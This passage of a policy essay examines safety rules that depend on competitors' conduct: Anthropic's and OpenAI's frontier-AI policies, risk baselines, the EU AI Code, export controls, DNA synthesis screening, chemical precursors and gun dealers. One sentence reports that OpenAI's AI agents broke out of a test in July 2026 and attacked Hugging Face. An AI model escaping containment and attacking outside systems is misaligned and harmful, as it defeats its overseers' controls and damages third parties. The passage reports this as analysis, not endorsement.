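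Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, states that the risk to society depends on what several developers do. It argues that if one paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

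The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that can automate AI research. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even the best-resourced states couldn't cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish reports on the results. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide standard alone.

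Under version 2.2, Anthropic's safeguards were strict by default and a careless rival could loosen them, whereas version 3.4 starts from Anthropic's own plan and lists, in an appendix, three situations involving competitors in which it becomes stricter. If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety and will delay to do so. If a competitor has introduced a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will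 make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

None of the three covers a market in which a competitor has an equally capable model and poor safeguards. The old clause addressed exactly this market. Anthropic now makes no promise to stop in such a market, though it says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a blunter description from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who says the third version abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

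In exchange, Anthropic accepted more procedural requirements for cases where it judges that the risk from the whole industry's systems is high but goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small. It must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how much the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the report alone. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight powers, must also approve it. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution looks small.

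These provisions may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. METR, an outside tester, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even so, Anthropic's promise to delay also depends on no competitor being close behind, and it lapses if Anthropic lacks clear evidence of this. Because rivals keep their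 research secret, Anthropic is less likely to have that evidence the more serious competitors there are.

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and had also concluded that its coming Astra model might have reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the framework's grades on 5 November, when it gave GPT-6 Cyber a Critical rating in cybersecurity and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It is uncertain whether the rewritten framework will keep the clause on rivals.

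Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reported that the company was also holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards. OpenAI's written rules allowed it to lower its safeguards to match a careless rival's, but it chose to slow down after a scare of its own. This is some evidence that these clauses set a minimum level of caution and don't describe how cautious a company will be. The evidence is weak because the summer's events gave OpenAI reasons to slow down that had nothing to do with its competitors.

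### Finding out what a rival has

To use a clause like OpenAI's honestly, a company has to establish three things about products it doesn't control. Williams and colleagues find that each is hard to establish.

The company must first determine that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter protections without having decided whether the model needed them, and explained that the evaluations were inherently difficult. For a rival's model, the company may have little more than published test scores and press releases, which can be incomplete or exaggerated and often rely on different tests.

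The developer must then confirm that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Competitors keep some safeguards secret. Others take effect before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, and an outsider who queries the finished model may not notice them. Two developers can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards. Without such measurements, a company can only guess how its safeguards compare with a rival's.

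Last, the company must judge that lowering its safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Neither "meaningfully" in OpenAI's clause nor "small" in Anthropic's old one is defined numerically. The judgement must hold for every kind of harm the safeguard prevents, so meeting the three conditions for misuse is not enough if the safeguard also protects ordinary users.

The mistakes that matter in the first two steps are overrating the rival's capability and underrating the rival's safeguards, because either one leads the company to conclude that it may relax its own safeguards. Companies also tend to overestimate their own safety measures, and competitive pressure strengthens this tendency.

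This problem gets worse as the number of suppliers grows. Suppose a company has five rivals, all of them careful, and a 10% chance of wrongly judging any one of them to be lax. That figure is invented, but not unreasonable given how little outsiders can see. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one rival looks lax is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten rivals it is 65%. Because one apparently lax rival is enough to trigger the rule, it can take effect in a crowded market even when every company is careful.

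Cooperation between companies could reduce these errors. OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models, and an auditor with access to several companies could reduce the errors further. Such an auditor would also remove a conflict of interest, because these clauses let a company decide whether it may relax its safeguards when doing so saves it money.

Courts may also reject the reasoning of a company that relaxes a safeguard on these grounds. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the illness, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. An AI company might be in a worse position than the mines, because adopting the safeguard showed that it foresaw the harm.

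### Which world to compare with

Comparing a model with rival models is one way for a developer to choose a baseline for measuring risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI, for instance one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as a world that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of safety policies found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

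The main concern raised in the paper about post-AI baselines is that each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose the starting risk is 100, every company releases a model only if it adds no more than 5% to the risk that already exists, and every release uses the full allowance.

| Releases so far | Total risk | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
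| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 14 | 198 | 5% | 98% |
| 20 | 265 | 5% | 165% |

After *k* releases the risk is 100 × 1.05*ᵏ*, so it nearly doubles by the fourteenth, even though no company has broken the rule or misreported anything. This happens because each release raises the baseline from which the next company measures. A stricter allowance of 1% only delays the doubling to about the 70th release.

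Releases accumulate faster when there are more suppliers. One company that releases two models a year takes seven years to reach 14 releases, while six such companies take 14 months. If a regulator gave the whole industry a single allowance, measured from a fixed starting point, the number of companies would affect only how fast they used it up.

Not every release will use the full 5%, and many will add no risk, so the example shows that such a rule puts no ceiling on risk but doesn't forecast how fast risk will climb. Williams and colleagues call the same process a "boiling frog" and note that the industry's own association has warned of "risk creep".

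Holding the baseline at 2023 makes the fifteenth model with a given ability look as dangerous as the first, although stopping the fifteenth would prevent nothing. A fixed baseline also gets harder to measure, because testers need people who work without modern AI, and those people become harder to find and less typical every year.

One baseline shows the total danger and the other shows what a single company adds to it, so a developer can use both. Anthropic's current policy comes close to this. It defines the threshold for novel biological weapons relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Anthropic considers competitors only later, when deciding whether to proceed despite a high level of risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly recommends that developers across the industry say which baseline they use and be ready to reduce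 the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

Some people reject the second comparison altogether. The online essay *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical laboratory that does dangerous virus research so carelessly that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. Its staff could hardly excuse this by pointing to other laboratories. One reader commented on the essay that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each one's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. The reply gave an example with three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2% with all three developers and 96% with two. The third therefore adds only about three percentage points, a thirtieth of the total, even though it is 80% likely to cause a disaster itself. The marginal figure is most misleading when the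 danger is greatest. When the probabilities are small, it is a fair measure of what each developer contributes. If three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, each adds about one percentage point to the total.

### Railways and the European code

Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers. Comparisons with existing products are nevertheless common in safety engineering. European railways use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than the existing state of the art. A new metro may therefore be slightly worse in one respect if it makes up for that in another.

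GAMAB resembles the AI companies' comparison but differs in two respects. It allows no extra risk, so risk cannot rise from one system to the next as it does in the table. It also compares a new system with one that the authorities have already accepted as safe enough, whereas a rival's unprotected AI model merely happened to be on the market. However, GAMAB does little to account for the number of systems. If a city opens a second metro line exactly as safe as the first, the line passes the test, but the city has more accidents in total because more trains are running.

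The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and companies may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code's safety rules, a signatory can do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can be another company's product. The reference must have been through a full risk assessment under the Code or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The signatory needs enough insight into the reference model to make the comparison, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think the reference itself unacceptably risky. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant capability tests, apart from a negligible margin. A careless competitor's model therefore shouldn't qualify as a reference, however widely people use it. The requirement about reasonable grounds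 matters most for models that were already on sale, because they hadn't been through the Code's assessment.

For security, by contrast, the Code requires signatories to protect a model against theft unless its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A rival's release can therefore remove the requirement completely, even if the rival acted irresponsibly. The reasoning is stronger here than for misuse, since a thief gains little from stealing something worse than what is free. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release, so the baseline won't fall later. The weak point is the word "inferior", because a model can be worse than the best open one on average but better at one dangerous task, which is the sort of difference that separated Mythos from its rivals in June.

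Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code seems to permit comparison with competitors for security when the competitor's model is open, but that it is less clear whether the Code permits this for safety. Their doubt concerns a company that wants to accept more risk because others have. The provision on similarly safe models wouldn't help such a company much.

### Foreign availability in US export law

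American exporters have argued for decades that a licence requirement is pointless when foreign competitors sell the same goods. Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations sets out a procedure for deciding whether they are right about items that the government controls for national security reasons. The test is whether foreign availability makes the control ineffective.

The item must be available in fact to the country in question, which means that the country makes it or can get it from a third country. It must come from outside the United States and be of comparable quality, judged by its function, underlying technology, performance, service life and ease of maintenance. There must also be enough of it. For a hostile country, that means enough to meet its military needs, so that American sales would add nothing significant to its military strength. A single smuggled machine therefore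 doesn't count as availability if the army needs a thousand, though one copy of a pathogen design or a software exploit might be enough.

An exporter or one of the technical advisory committees that include industry members can start a case by presenting evidence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security investigates and consults the Defense Department and other agencies, and the Secretary of Commerce decides. Even a positive finding doesn't always end the control. The President can keep it in place for a limited period if lifting it would harm national security, and the government must then negotiate with the other supplying countries to get them to restrict their own sales. This gives the government a chance to turn a unilateral control into a shared one before lifting it. The AI companies' clauses have no equivalent of this negotiation, apart from Anthropic's promise to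 lobby.

In 2015 the department used the procedure for plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon. After a petition from the industry's trade association, it found that China could get comparable machines from a Chinese manufacturer and lifted the control. In October 2023 it imposed controls on certain advanced etching machines. The two decisions don't necessarily conflict, because the later one covered specific, more demanding processes. But they show that such a finding can go out of date quickly, since a foreign equivalent of last year's machine is no evidence that this year's has one.

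The test would have given Anthropic limited help in June. Its main comparison was GPT-5.5, which doesn't count because it is American. Kimi K2.7 is Chinese and would count, but Anthropic had shown only that Kimi K2.7 could find the bugs in one report, which falls well short of showing that the model as a whole is of comparable quality. The test excludes domestic rivals on the assumption that Washington can restrain them at any time, even though they matter greatly to whether a control reduces harm.

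### Encryption

The longest argument over foreign availability has been about encryption software. Until 1996 the State Department licensed most encryption exports as munitions, alongside missiles and tanks. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and export limits were based on the strength of the cipher, which depends partly on the length of the secret key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possible keys. Netscape, whose browser most people then used, sold a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found the key to a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days using spare time on his institute's computers.

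By then strong encryption was already available outside the United States. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon spread overseas through the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case without charging him. Foreign companies also sold encryption products, and the mathematics was in textbooks.

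In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's, where exporters might have expected to use the foreign availability test to argue that comparable products were available abroad. But his order, Executive Order 13026, said the test would not apply to encryption. Clinton determined that exporting these products could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed or seemed to exist, and that nobody could debate the facts about foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information.

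The government dropped the controls anyway, within a little over three years. The Commerce Department first allowed 56-bit keys for companies that promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Late that year the United States persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 exporting countries, to limit strong mass-market encryption too, but the agreement did not cover freely published software and many members applied it loosely. In 1999 a team led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to sell encryption of any key length to nongovernmental customers in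 all but a few embargoed countries, after a one-time review.

Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar repeated an earlier count of encryption products in 2016, when American and British officials were asking for a way into encrypted messages. They found 865 products from 55 countries, of which 546, or nearly two thirds, came from outside the United States. Germany had the most of these, with 112. About 44% of the foreign products were free, and about a third were open source. They concluded that a law requiring American companies to weaken their products would mostly catch people too careless to switch. They didn't test the products, so the survey shows that alternatives exist but not how many are any good. They saw no reason to think that foreign products were worse.

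This history gives supporters of availability tests a strong case. A control that stops nobody still costs the companies that obey it, because competitors get the sales and the experience. The encryption controls also harmed the public. Foreign customers of American companies got weak protection against criminals. Developers had to support the weak ciphers, and many servers still accepted them long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use these ciphers to break into supposedly secure connections, a flaw known as FREAK. If a foreign availability test had actually been applied, it might have ended the controls before the weak ciphers spread so far.

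The case against taking rival suppliers into account starts from the fact that people don't use every product available to them. In the 1990s a foreign criminal could have found strong encryption, but many didn't bother, and a browser that encrypted weakly by default left their messages readable. Controlling the most popular supplier can therefore matter even when hundreds of alternatives exist, because careless people often don't know about the alternatives or find switching too much trouble. In 1996 an expert committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, took a middle position, recommending that the government progressively relax the controls on encryption but not abolish them.

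Opponents can add that such a test rewards the country with the weakest controls. If every government lifts its controls once any other government allows sales, the loosest exporter sets the rule for all, just as the least careful AI company sets the floor under OpenAI's clause. The presidential override exists to prevent this. Washington tried that remedy with encryption, but it failed because anyone with a computer could copy the product and several governments didn't want to restrict it. It is more likely to work where there are few suppliers and each needs a large factory.

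The remaining disagreement is about the value of delay. American limits on commercial encryption lasted for most of the 1990s, while alternatives multiplied abroad. The limits were worth having if what the agencies learned from weakly protected messages in those years outweighed the lost sales and weakened security. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because what the agencies read is still covered by the secrecy that Clinton invoked in 1996.

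## Buyers who look for the least careful supplier

In the town with four key shops, the later shops added no burglaries because all of them served everybody. Suppose three of them ask for proof of address and the fourth doesn't. The checks stop only the burglars who don't know about the fourth shop or won't cross town to reach it. A determined burglar will go to the fourth shop, so the risk from determined burglars depends on the least careful shop rather than on the average level of care.

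If key-copying shops differ in how careful they are, each new shop makes it more likely that at least one in town will copy any key without asking, so total risk can rise with the number of suppliers.

### The weakest of *n* safeguards

Give each supplier's safeguards a score between 0, which lets every misuser through, and 1, which stops them all. Suppose the scores are spread evenly, so that a supplier is as likely to score 0.1 as 0.9. A single supplier then has an expected score of 0.5. With *n* suppliers, the weakest scores above some level *s* only if all of them do, and the chance of that is (1 − *s*)*ⁿ*. Adding up this chance over every level from 0 to 1 gives the expected score of the weakest:

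*∫₀¹ (1 − s)ⁿ ds = 1/(n + 1)*.

| Suppliers (*n*) | Average score | Expected score of the weakest | Weakest, if the law requires at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Without a legal minimum, the average level of care stays the same as the market grows, so an inspector who sampled a few companies each year would notice nothing wrong. But the least careful supplier's expected level of care falls, mostly as the first few competitors enter. It falls by 0.3 when the market grows from one supplier to four, and by 0.05 when it grows from nine to nineteen.

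The formula assumes that the buyer can find and reach every supplier. If he can compare only three, he faces an expected score of 1/4 whether the market has three suppliers or three hundred. He may also find it hard to switch suppliers, as some users of AI models would.

The formula also assumes that each supplier's care is independent of the others'. If they all run the same screening software under the same rules, a tenth supplier is no weaker than the first nine, but a flaw in the software leaves all ten vulnerable. Competition can lower the weakest score below what the formula predicts, because careful companies that lose orders to a careless one may cut their own checks to keep up.

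Whether care is spread evenly among suppliers matters less. If 19 out of 20 suppliers in a market of 200 were flawless, a buyer would still have ten others to choose from.

The last column shows the effect of a legal minimum that raises every company below 0.6 to exactly 0.6 and leaves the rest unchanged. The expected score of the weakest company is then *0.6 + 0.4ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)*, which is almost exactly 0.6 once there are four or more suppliers. Beyond that point, the score of the weakest supplier the determined buyer can find depends on the level of the minimum, and adding suppliers makes almost no difference. This holds only if the law covers every supplier he can buy from, since a single foreign company that scores 0.1 and ships abroad would bring the lowest score available to him back down to 0.1.

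### DNA made to order

DNA synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them, then ship it to the customers. Almost all of it is used in ordinary research, such as work on medicines and crops. Someone could try to use the service to build a dangerous virus, although no one is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

Careful companies guard against this with two checks. In sequence screening, software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. In customer screening, staff may check the buyer's institution, publication record and whether they appear on sanctions lists. If the software flags an order, the company asks the customer what it is for before deciding whether to make it.

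Since 2009 a group of large suppliers, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has screened voluntarily, and its members handle an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. A determined buyer, however, cares about the number of companies outside the group. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) estimates that roughly 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Market share and number of companies can differ a lot. The United States has 55% of the world market, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), more than twice its share of the companies.

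Companies that don't screen have an advantage over those that do. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, complains that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away a paying customer. He writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a provider that skips all this "may win the order". Gammack has an interest, since he is asking Congress to impose the same expense on his less careful competitors, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) describes the market in the same way.

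Sequence-screening software is free or cheap, so most of the expense is in checking customers. The Institute for Progress cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. A typical gene-length order is worth $70 to $210. For a customer who orders only once, the human check costs between 7% and 20% of the order's price, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. Cheaper checks would narrow the careless company's advantage but wouldn't give it a reason to start checking, because nearly all the benefit of preventing an epidemic goes to other people.

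In a published test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 38 providers for genetic material from the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and 36 shipped it. Specialists strongly disputed this kind of test's method, and the result doesn't mean that 36 companies would have supplied a terrorist. The Institute for Progress reports that several unpublished studies, conducted with industry and government, also found current screening inadequate against a determined buyer. The report's writers contributed to one of those studies and work for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA screening.

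If the result is even roughly right, a buyer who picked one of the 38 suppliers at random would have succeeded about 95% of the time. Closing the careless companies would therefore have achieved little until the others improved.

Governments have started to replace voluntary screening of DNA orders with rules. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Under a 2024 framework, researchers with federal grants were to buy only from companies that screened, but the companies could vouch for their own screening. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Grant holders must buy from certified suppliers, who have to screen with software that a federal standards agency has verified, check their customers, report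 flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The agency will also test the suppliers itself. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal money for up to five years.

The policy binds buyers who take federal research money. A company that sells only to private customers can carry on unchanged, and someone planning misuse is unlikely to be spending a federal grant. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised two further gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. The policy applies only in the United States, and it covers newly made benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, but not the many already in use.

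Two bills in Congress would extend screening to every supplier, which is the condition for the last column of the table. Congress had passed neither by 12 November, when NTI urged it to merge them. The European Union has put screening into its proposed Biotech Act, New Zealand has introduced legislation, and Britain has named mandatory screening as a priority. None of these measures would cover the third of suppliers that are in China.

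Buyers may extend the screening rules to companies that the law doesn't cover. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign companies to adopt screening to keep their American customers, and a German provider told the Institute for Progress that it had bought a better screening tool for that reason. This works on companies that want the business of American universities, but the supplier that a misuser is looking for may not want it.

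A legal minimum could also reduce the number of suppliers, if small companies can't afford to meet it and leave the market to a few large ones. Hopkins lists the risk that large companies will capture the rules. AEI thinks this is unlikely, because the market is fragmented, the tools are cheap and regulators can fit the requirements to different kinds of business.

### Chemicals for Iraq

Iraq was a determined buyer of materials for chemical weapons over several years in the 1980s. Mustard gas and nerve agents are made from precursors, chemicals that are also used in products such as dyes, inks and pesticides. Iraq began production in batches early in the decade and at first relied heavily on foreign suppliers. It used mustard gas against Iran from the middle of 1983 and the nerve agent tabun in March 1984, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Programs*.

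In the mid-1970s, Iraqi officials asked Pfaudler, an equipment maker in Rochester, New York, for what they described as a pesticide plant, but the talks broke down when Pfaudler wanted to build a small pilot plant first. The Iraqis then approached Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain, which suspected the plant's real purpose and declined. West German companies eventually supplied much of the equipment. One of them sold corrosion-resistant vessels and pipes worth millions of dollars to Iraq's "State Enterprise for Pesticide Production", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The trail to Samarra* (1988).

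Iraq's purchases of chemicals followed the same pattern. In 1983 a Dutch trading company bought 500 tons of thiodiglycol, a solvent Iraq could use to make mustard gas, from a Belgian plant belonging to Phillips Petroleum. When an order for another 500 tons arrived the next year, Phillips became suspicious and refused it, and Iraq turned to other sources.

Governments reacted one at a time. On 12 April 1984, Britain began to require a licence for exports of eight chemicals, including thiodiglycol, to Iran or Iraq (Hansard, 1984). The United States and West Germany also tightened their rules that year, but the lists of chemicals differed from country to country, so a buyer blocked in one country could order from another. According to The Week's *How Western companies sneakily sold chemical weapons components to Syria and Iraq*, Iraq also bought in small amounts through a secret network spread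 over many countries. In 1992 the United Nations listed products from 17 German companies at Iraq's main chemical weapons site.

Middlemen ran much of this trade. In *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors*, Tucker (2008) used court documents and interviews with investigators to reconstruct the dealings of two of them. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, bought for Iraq, and Peter Walaschek, a German, arranged shipments to Iran. Although the two countries were at war, both got thiodiglycol from Alcolac, a small company in Baltimore. This is what one would expect if both sides were looking for the least careful seller, but few companies made the chemical, so they had few sellers to choose from anyway. Time reported that Alcolac later agreed to plead guilty to breaking export laws.

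In June 1985, at Australia's suggestion, 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels to align their export controls. The Australia Group, as it became known, agreed on a common list of precursors to control. Its members also accepted a rule against undercutting. A government that intends to approve a sale that another member recently refused must consult that member first. The rule is aimed at buyers who try one supplier after another, because it requires the next government to consult the one that refused.

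The group didn't stop the trade, but it made buyers work harder. Alcolac's chemicals left the United States under false descriptions in the late 1980s and travelled through Greece, Pakistan and Singapore, according to JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast*. Such detours cost money and create paperwork that customs officers may read.

Suppliers outside the group also became more important. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts* names companies and individuals in China, India and Russia among Iran's main sources since the war. None of the three countries belonged to the group in the 1990s, and only India has joined since, in 2018. The evidence probably overstates the shift, because it comes largely from American sanctions, which may fall more readily on Chinese or Russian sellers than on allied ones. A state can also become its own supplier,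 as Iraq did by building plants to make precursors.

Refusal works far better when there are few suppliers and all of them refuse. In 1990 the Pentagon needed thionyl chloride for America's own chemical weapons. Only two American companies, Occidental Chemical and Mobay, made enough of it. Both had policies against such sales and turned the Pentagon down, and officials considered using a 1950 law to compel them. Iraq had no such legal power over Phillips, but it could ask dozens of other companies. Buyers of nuclear equipment have also been able to bargain rival sellers down to looser conditions.

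### A few gun shops

American gun dealers seem to be the clearest example of a few careless suppliers. Police who recover a gun at a crime scene can ask the federal firearms agency, the ATF, to trace it to the shop that first sold it. According to a widely quoted figure from the ATF's *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000), about 1% of dealers sold 57% of the traced guns. ABC News' *Limited Sources for Guns Used in Crimes* (2004) reported on a gun-control group's study in which 120 dealers accounted for nearly 55,000 such guns.

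A large shop will sell more guns that end up in crimes than an equally careful small one, so the trace figure means little without the dealers' share of sales. *Firearms Dealers and Their Impact*, from Everytown, another gun-control group, attributes over half of all gun sales to 2.5% of dealers. If that share is exactly half, the largest 1% of dealers make between 20% and 50% of all sales. They can't sell more than the whole 2.5% does, and because they are its biggest members, they must sell at least two fifths of its share. If the dealers in the trace figures were simply the largest, and no more careless than the rest, we would expect them to account for 20% to 50% of traces, but they account for 57%.

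Sales volume therefore explains at least a third of the concentration and perhaps nearly nine tenths of it. These bounds are rough because the two figures may come from different years. Volume also explains less if the dealers with the most traces are not the largest. Traces are also poor evidence of carelessness. Lee noted on a law mailing list that many traces fail and that thieves had stolen some of the guns from lawful owners. *A Gross Deception* (2015), published by the gun lobby in America's 1st Freedom, points out that the ATF itself warned against inferring wrongdoing from a trace.

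Better evidence comes from Milwaukee, where a dealer with one of the highest trace counts in the country stopped selling small, cheap handguns in 1999 after bad publicity. Daniel Webster and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University later found that the number of recently sold guns recovered from criminals across the city fell by 44%. If criminals and the people who buy for them had all gone to the next most careless shop, that number would have barely changed.

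### Buyers who can't tell who is careless

The Milwaukee case supports the main objection to the weakest-supplier calculation, that few misusers search the market the way the formula assumes. A careless seller is also easier to catch than a careful one. After an earlier encounter with Alcolac, a customs official in Baltimore told his inspectors to watch for anything the company exported. In April 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Got Water, Not Nerve Gas Ingredient*, they spotted 120 tons of thiodiglycol with the wrong licence on its way to a barge, and Iran received drums of water instead.

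The ATF likewise knows which dealers to look at. It writes to those with 25 or more guns in a year that turned up in crimes soon after the sale, and the gun-control group Brady (2024) used these letters to name the dealers. But Everytown estimates that the ATF inspects the average dealer less than once in ten years. Detection also tends to come after some sales have gone through. That is tolerable for a shop whose guns do harm a few at a time, but much less so for a supplier of pathogen DNA.

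The Institute for Progress report bases its whole strategy for DNA on buyers not knowing which providers screen. A buyer who can't tell risks being reported with every order, so the report rejects the idea that one provider without screening undoes the work of the rest. Its model, developed with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande, allows for a buyer giving up beforehand, finding a provider that doesn't screen, getting caught, and trying again. In the model, raising the share of providers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once the share passes 50% to 60%. The report's target is 80%.

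A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a provider that screens catches 90% of dangerous orders, and that half the buyers it catches are arrested or give up, and the rest order again from another provider chosen at random.

| Share of providers that screen | Buyer who chooses blindly succeeds | Buyer who can spot a provider that doesn't screen succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 100% |
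| 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% |

For the blind buyer, only the share of suppliers that screen matters, so a market with 200 companies is as safe as one with 20 if the same proportion are careful. The informed buyer needs only one company that doesn't screen, and a larger market is more likely to contain one. The middle column also depends on buyers facing consequences when they are caught. If refusal has no consequences, the blind buyer keeps ordering and eventually succeeds unless screening is perfect.

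The Institute cites LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that led police to stolen cars, as evidence that partial coverage can work. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. This result fits poorly with the Institute's own model, in which 2% coverage would have almost no effect. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a professional thief steals repeatedly. If 2% of cars have a transmitter and he steals 100, the chance that at least one has a transmitter is 87%. Someone who needs a single delivery of DNA runs the risk of being caught only once or twice, and may care less about prison than a car thief does.

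It is also hard to keep attackers from learning which suppliers screen. The Institute's writers advise governments not to publish lists of the providers that do, because such a list would help attackers, just as an AI company does when it names a lax rival. But grant holders under the new American policy must buy from certified suppliers, so they need to know which ones are certified. A company missing from the list may still screen every order, but the list narrows an attacker's search. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, welcomed the policy the day after its release as a big step towards their goals, one of which is to keep bad actors guessing. A law that bound every supplier would remove the conflict within the United States, because a buyer could learn nothing useful from a list that included them all.

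## Competition among nuclear suppliers

Buyers of nuclear technology have often got careful governments to drop conditions they wanted to keep by letting each seller know that others were interested. This does more damage than finding the one seller who asks no questions, because in that case the other sellers can stay as careful as they were. Historians can follow this bargaining closely because every sale needed a government's approval and many of the files from the 1950s to the 1970s are now open.

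### What the sellers had to offer

A nuclear bomb needs a few kilograms of plutonium or a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A uranium-fuelled reactor produces plutonium, but the plutonium stays in the used fuel until someone separates it chemically, a process called reprocessing. Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that splits most easily. Most power reactors run on lightly enriched uranium, and a plant that makes this fuel can also make bomb material. A country with reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant therefore can't make the material for a bomb by itself.

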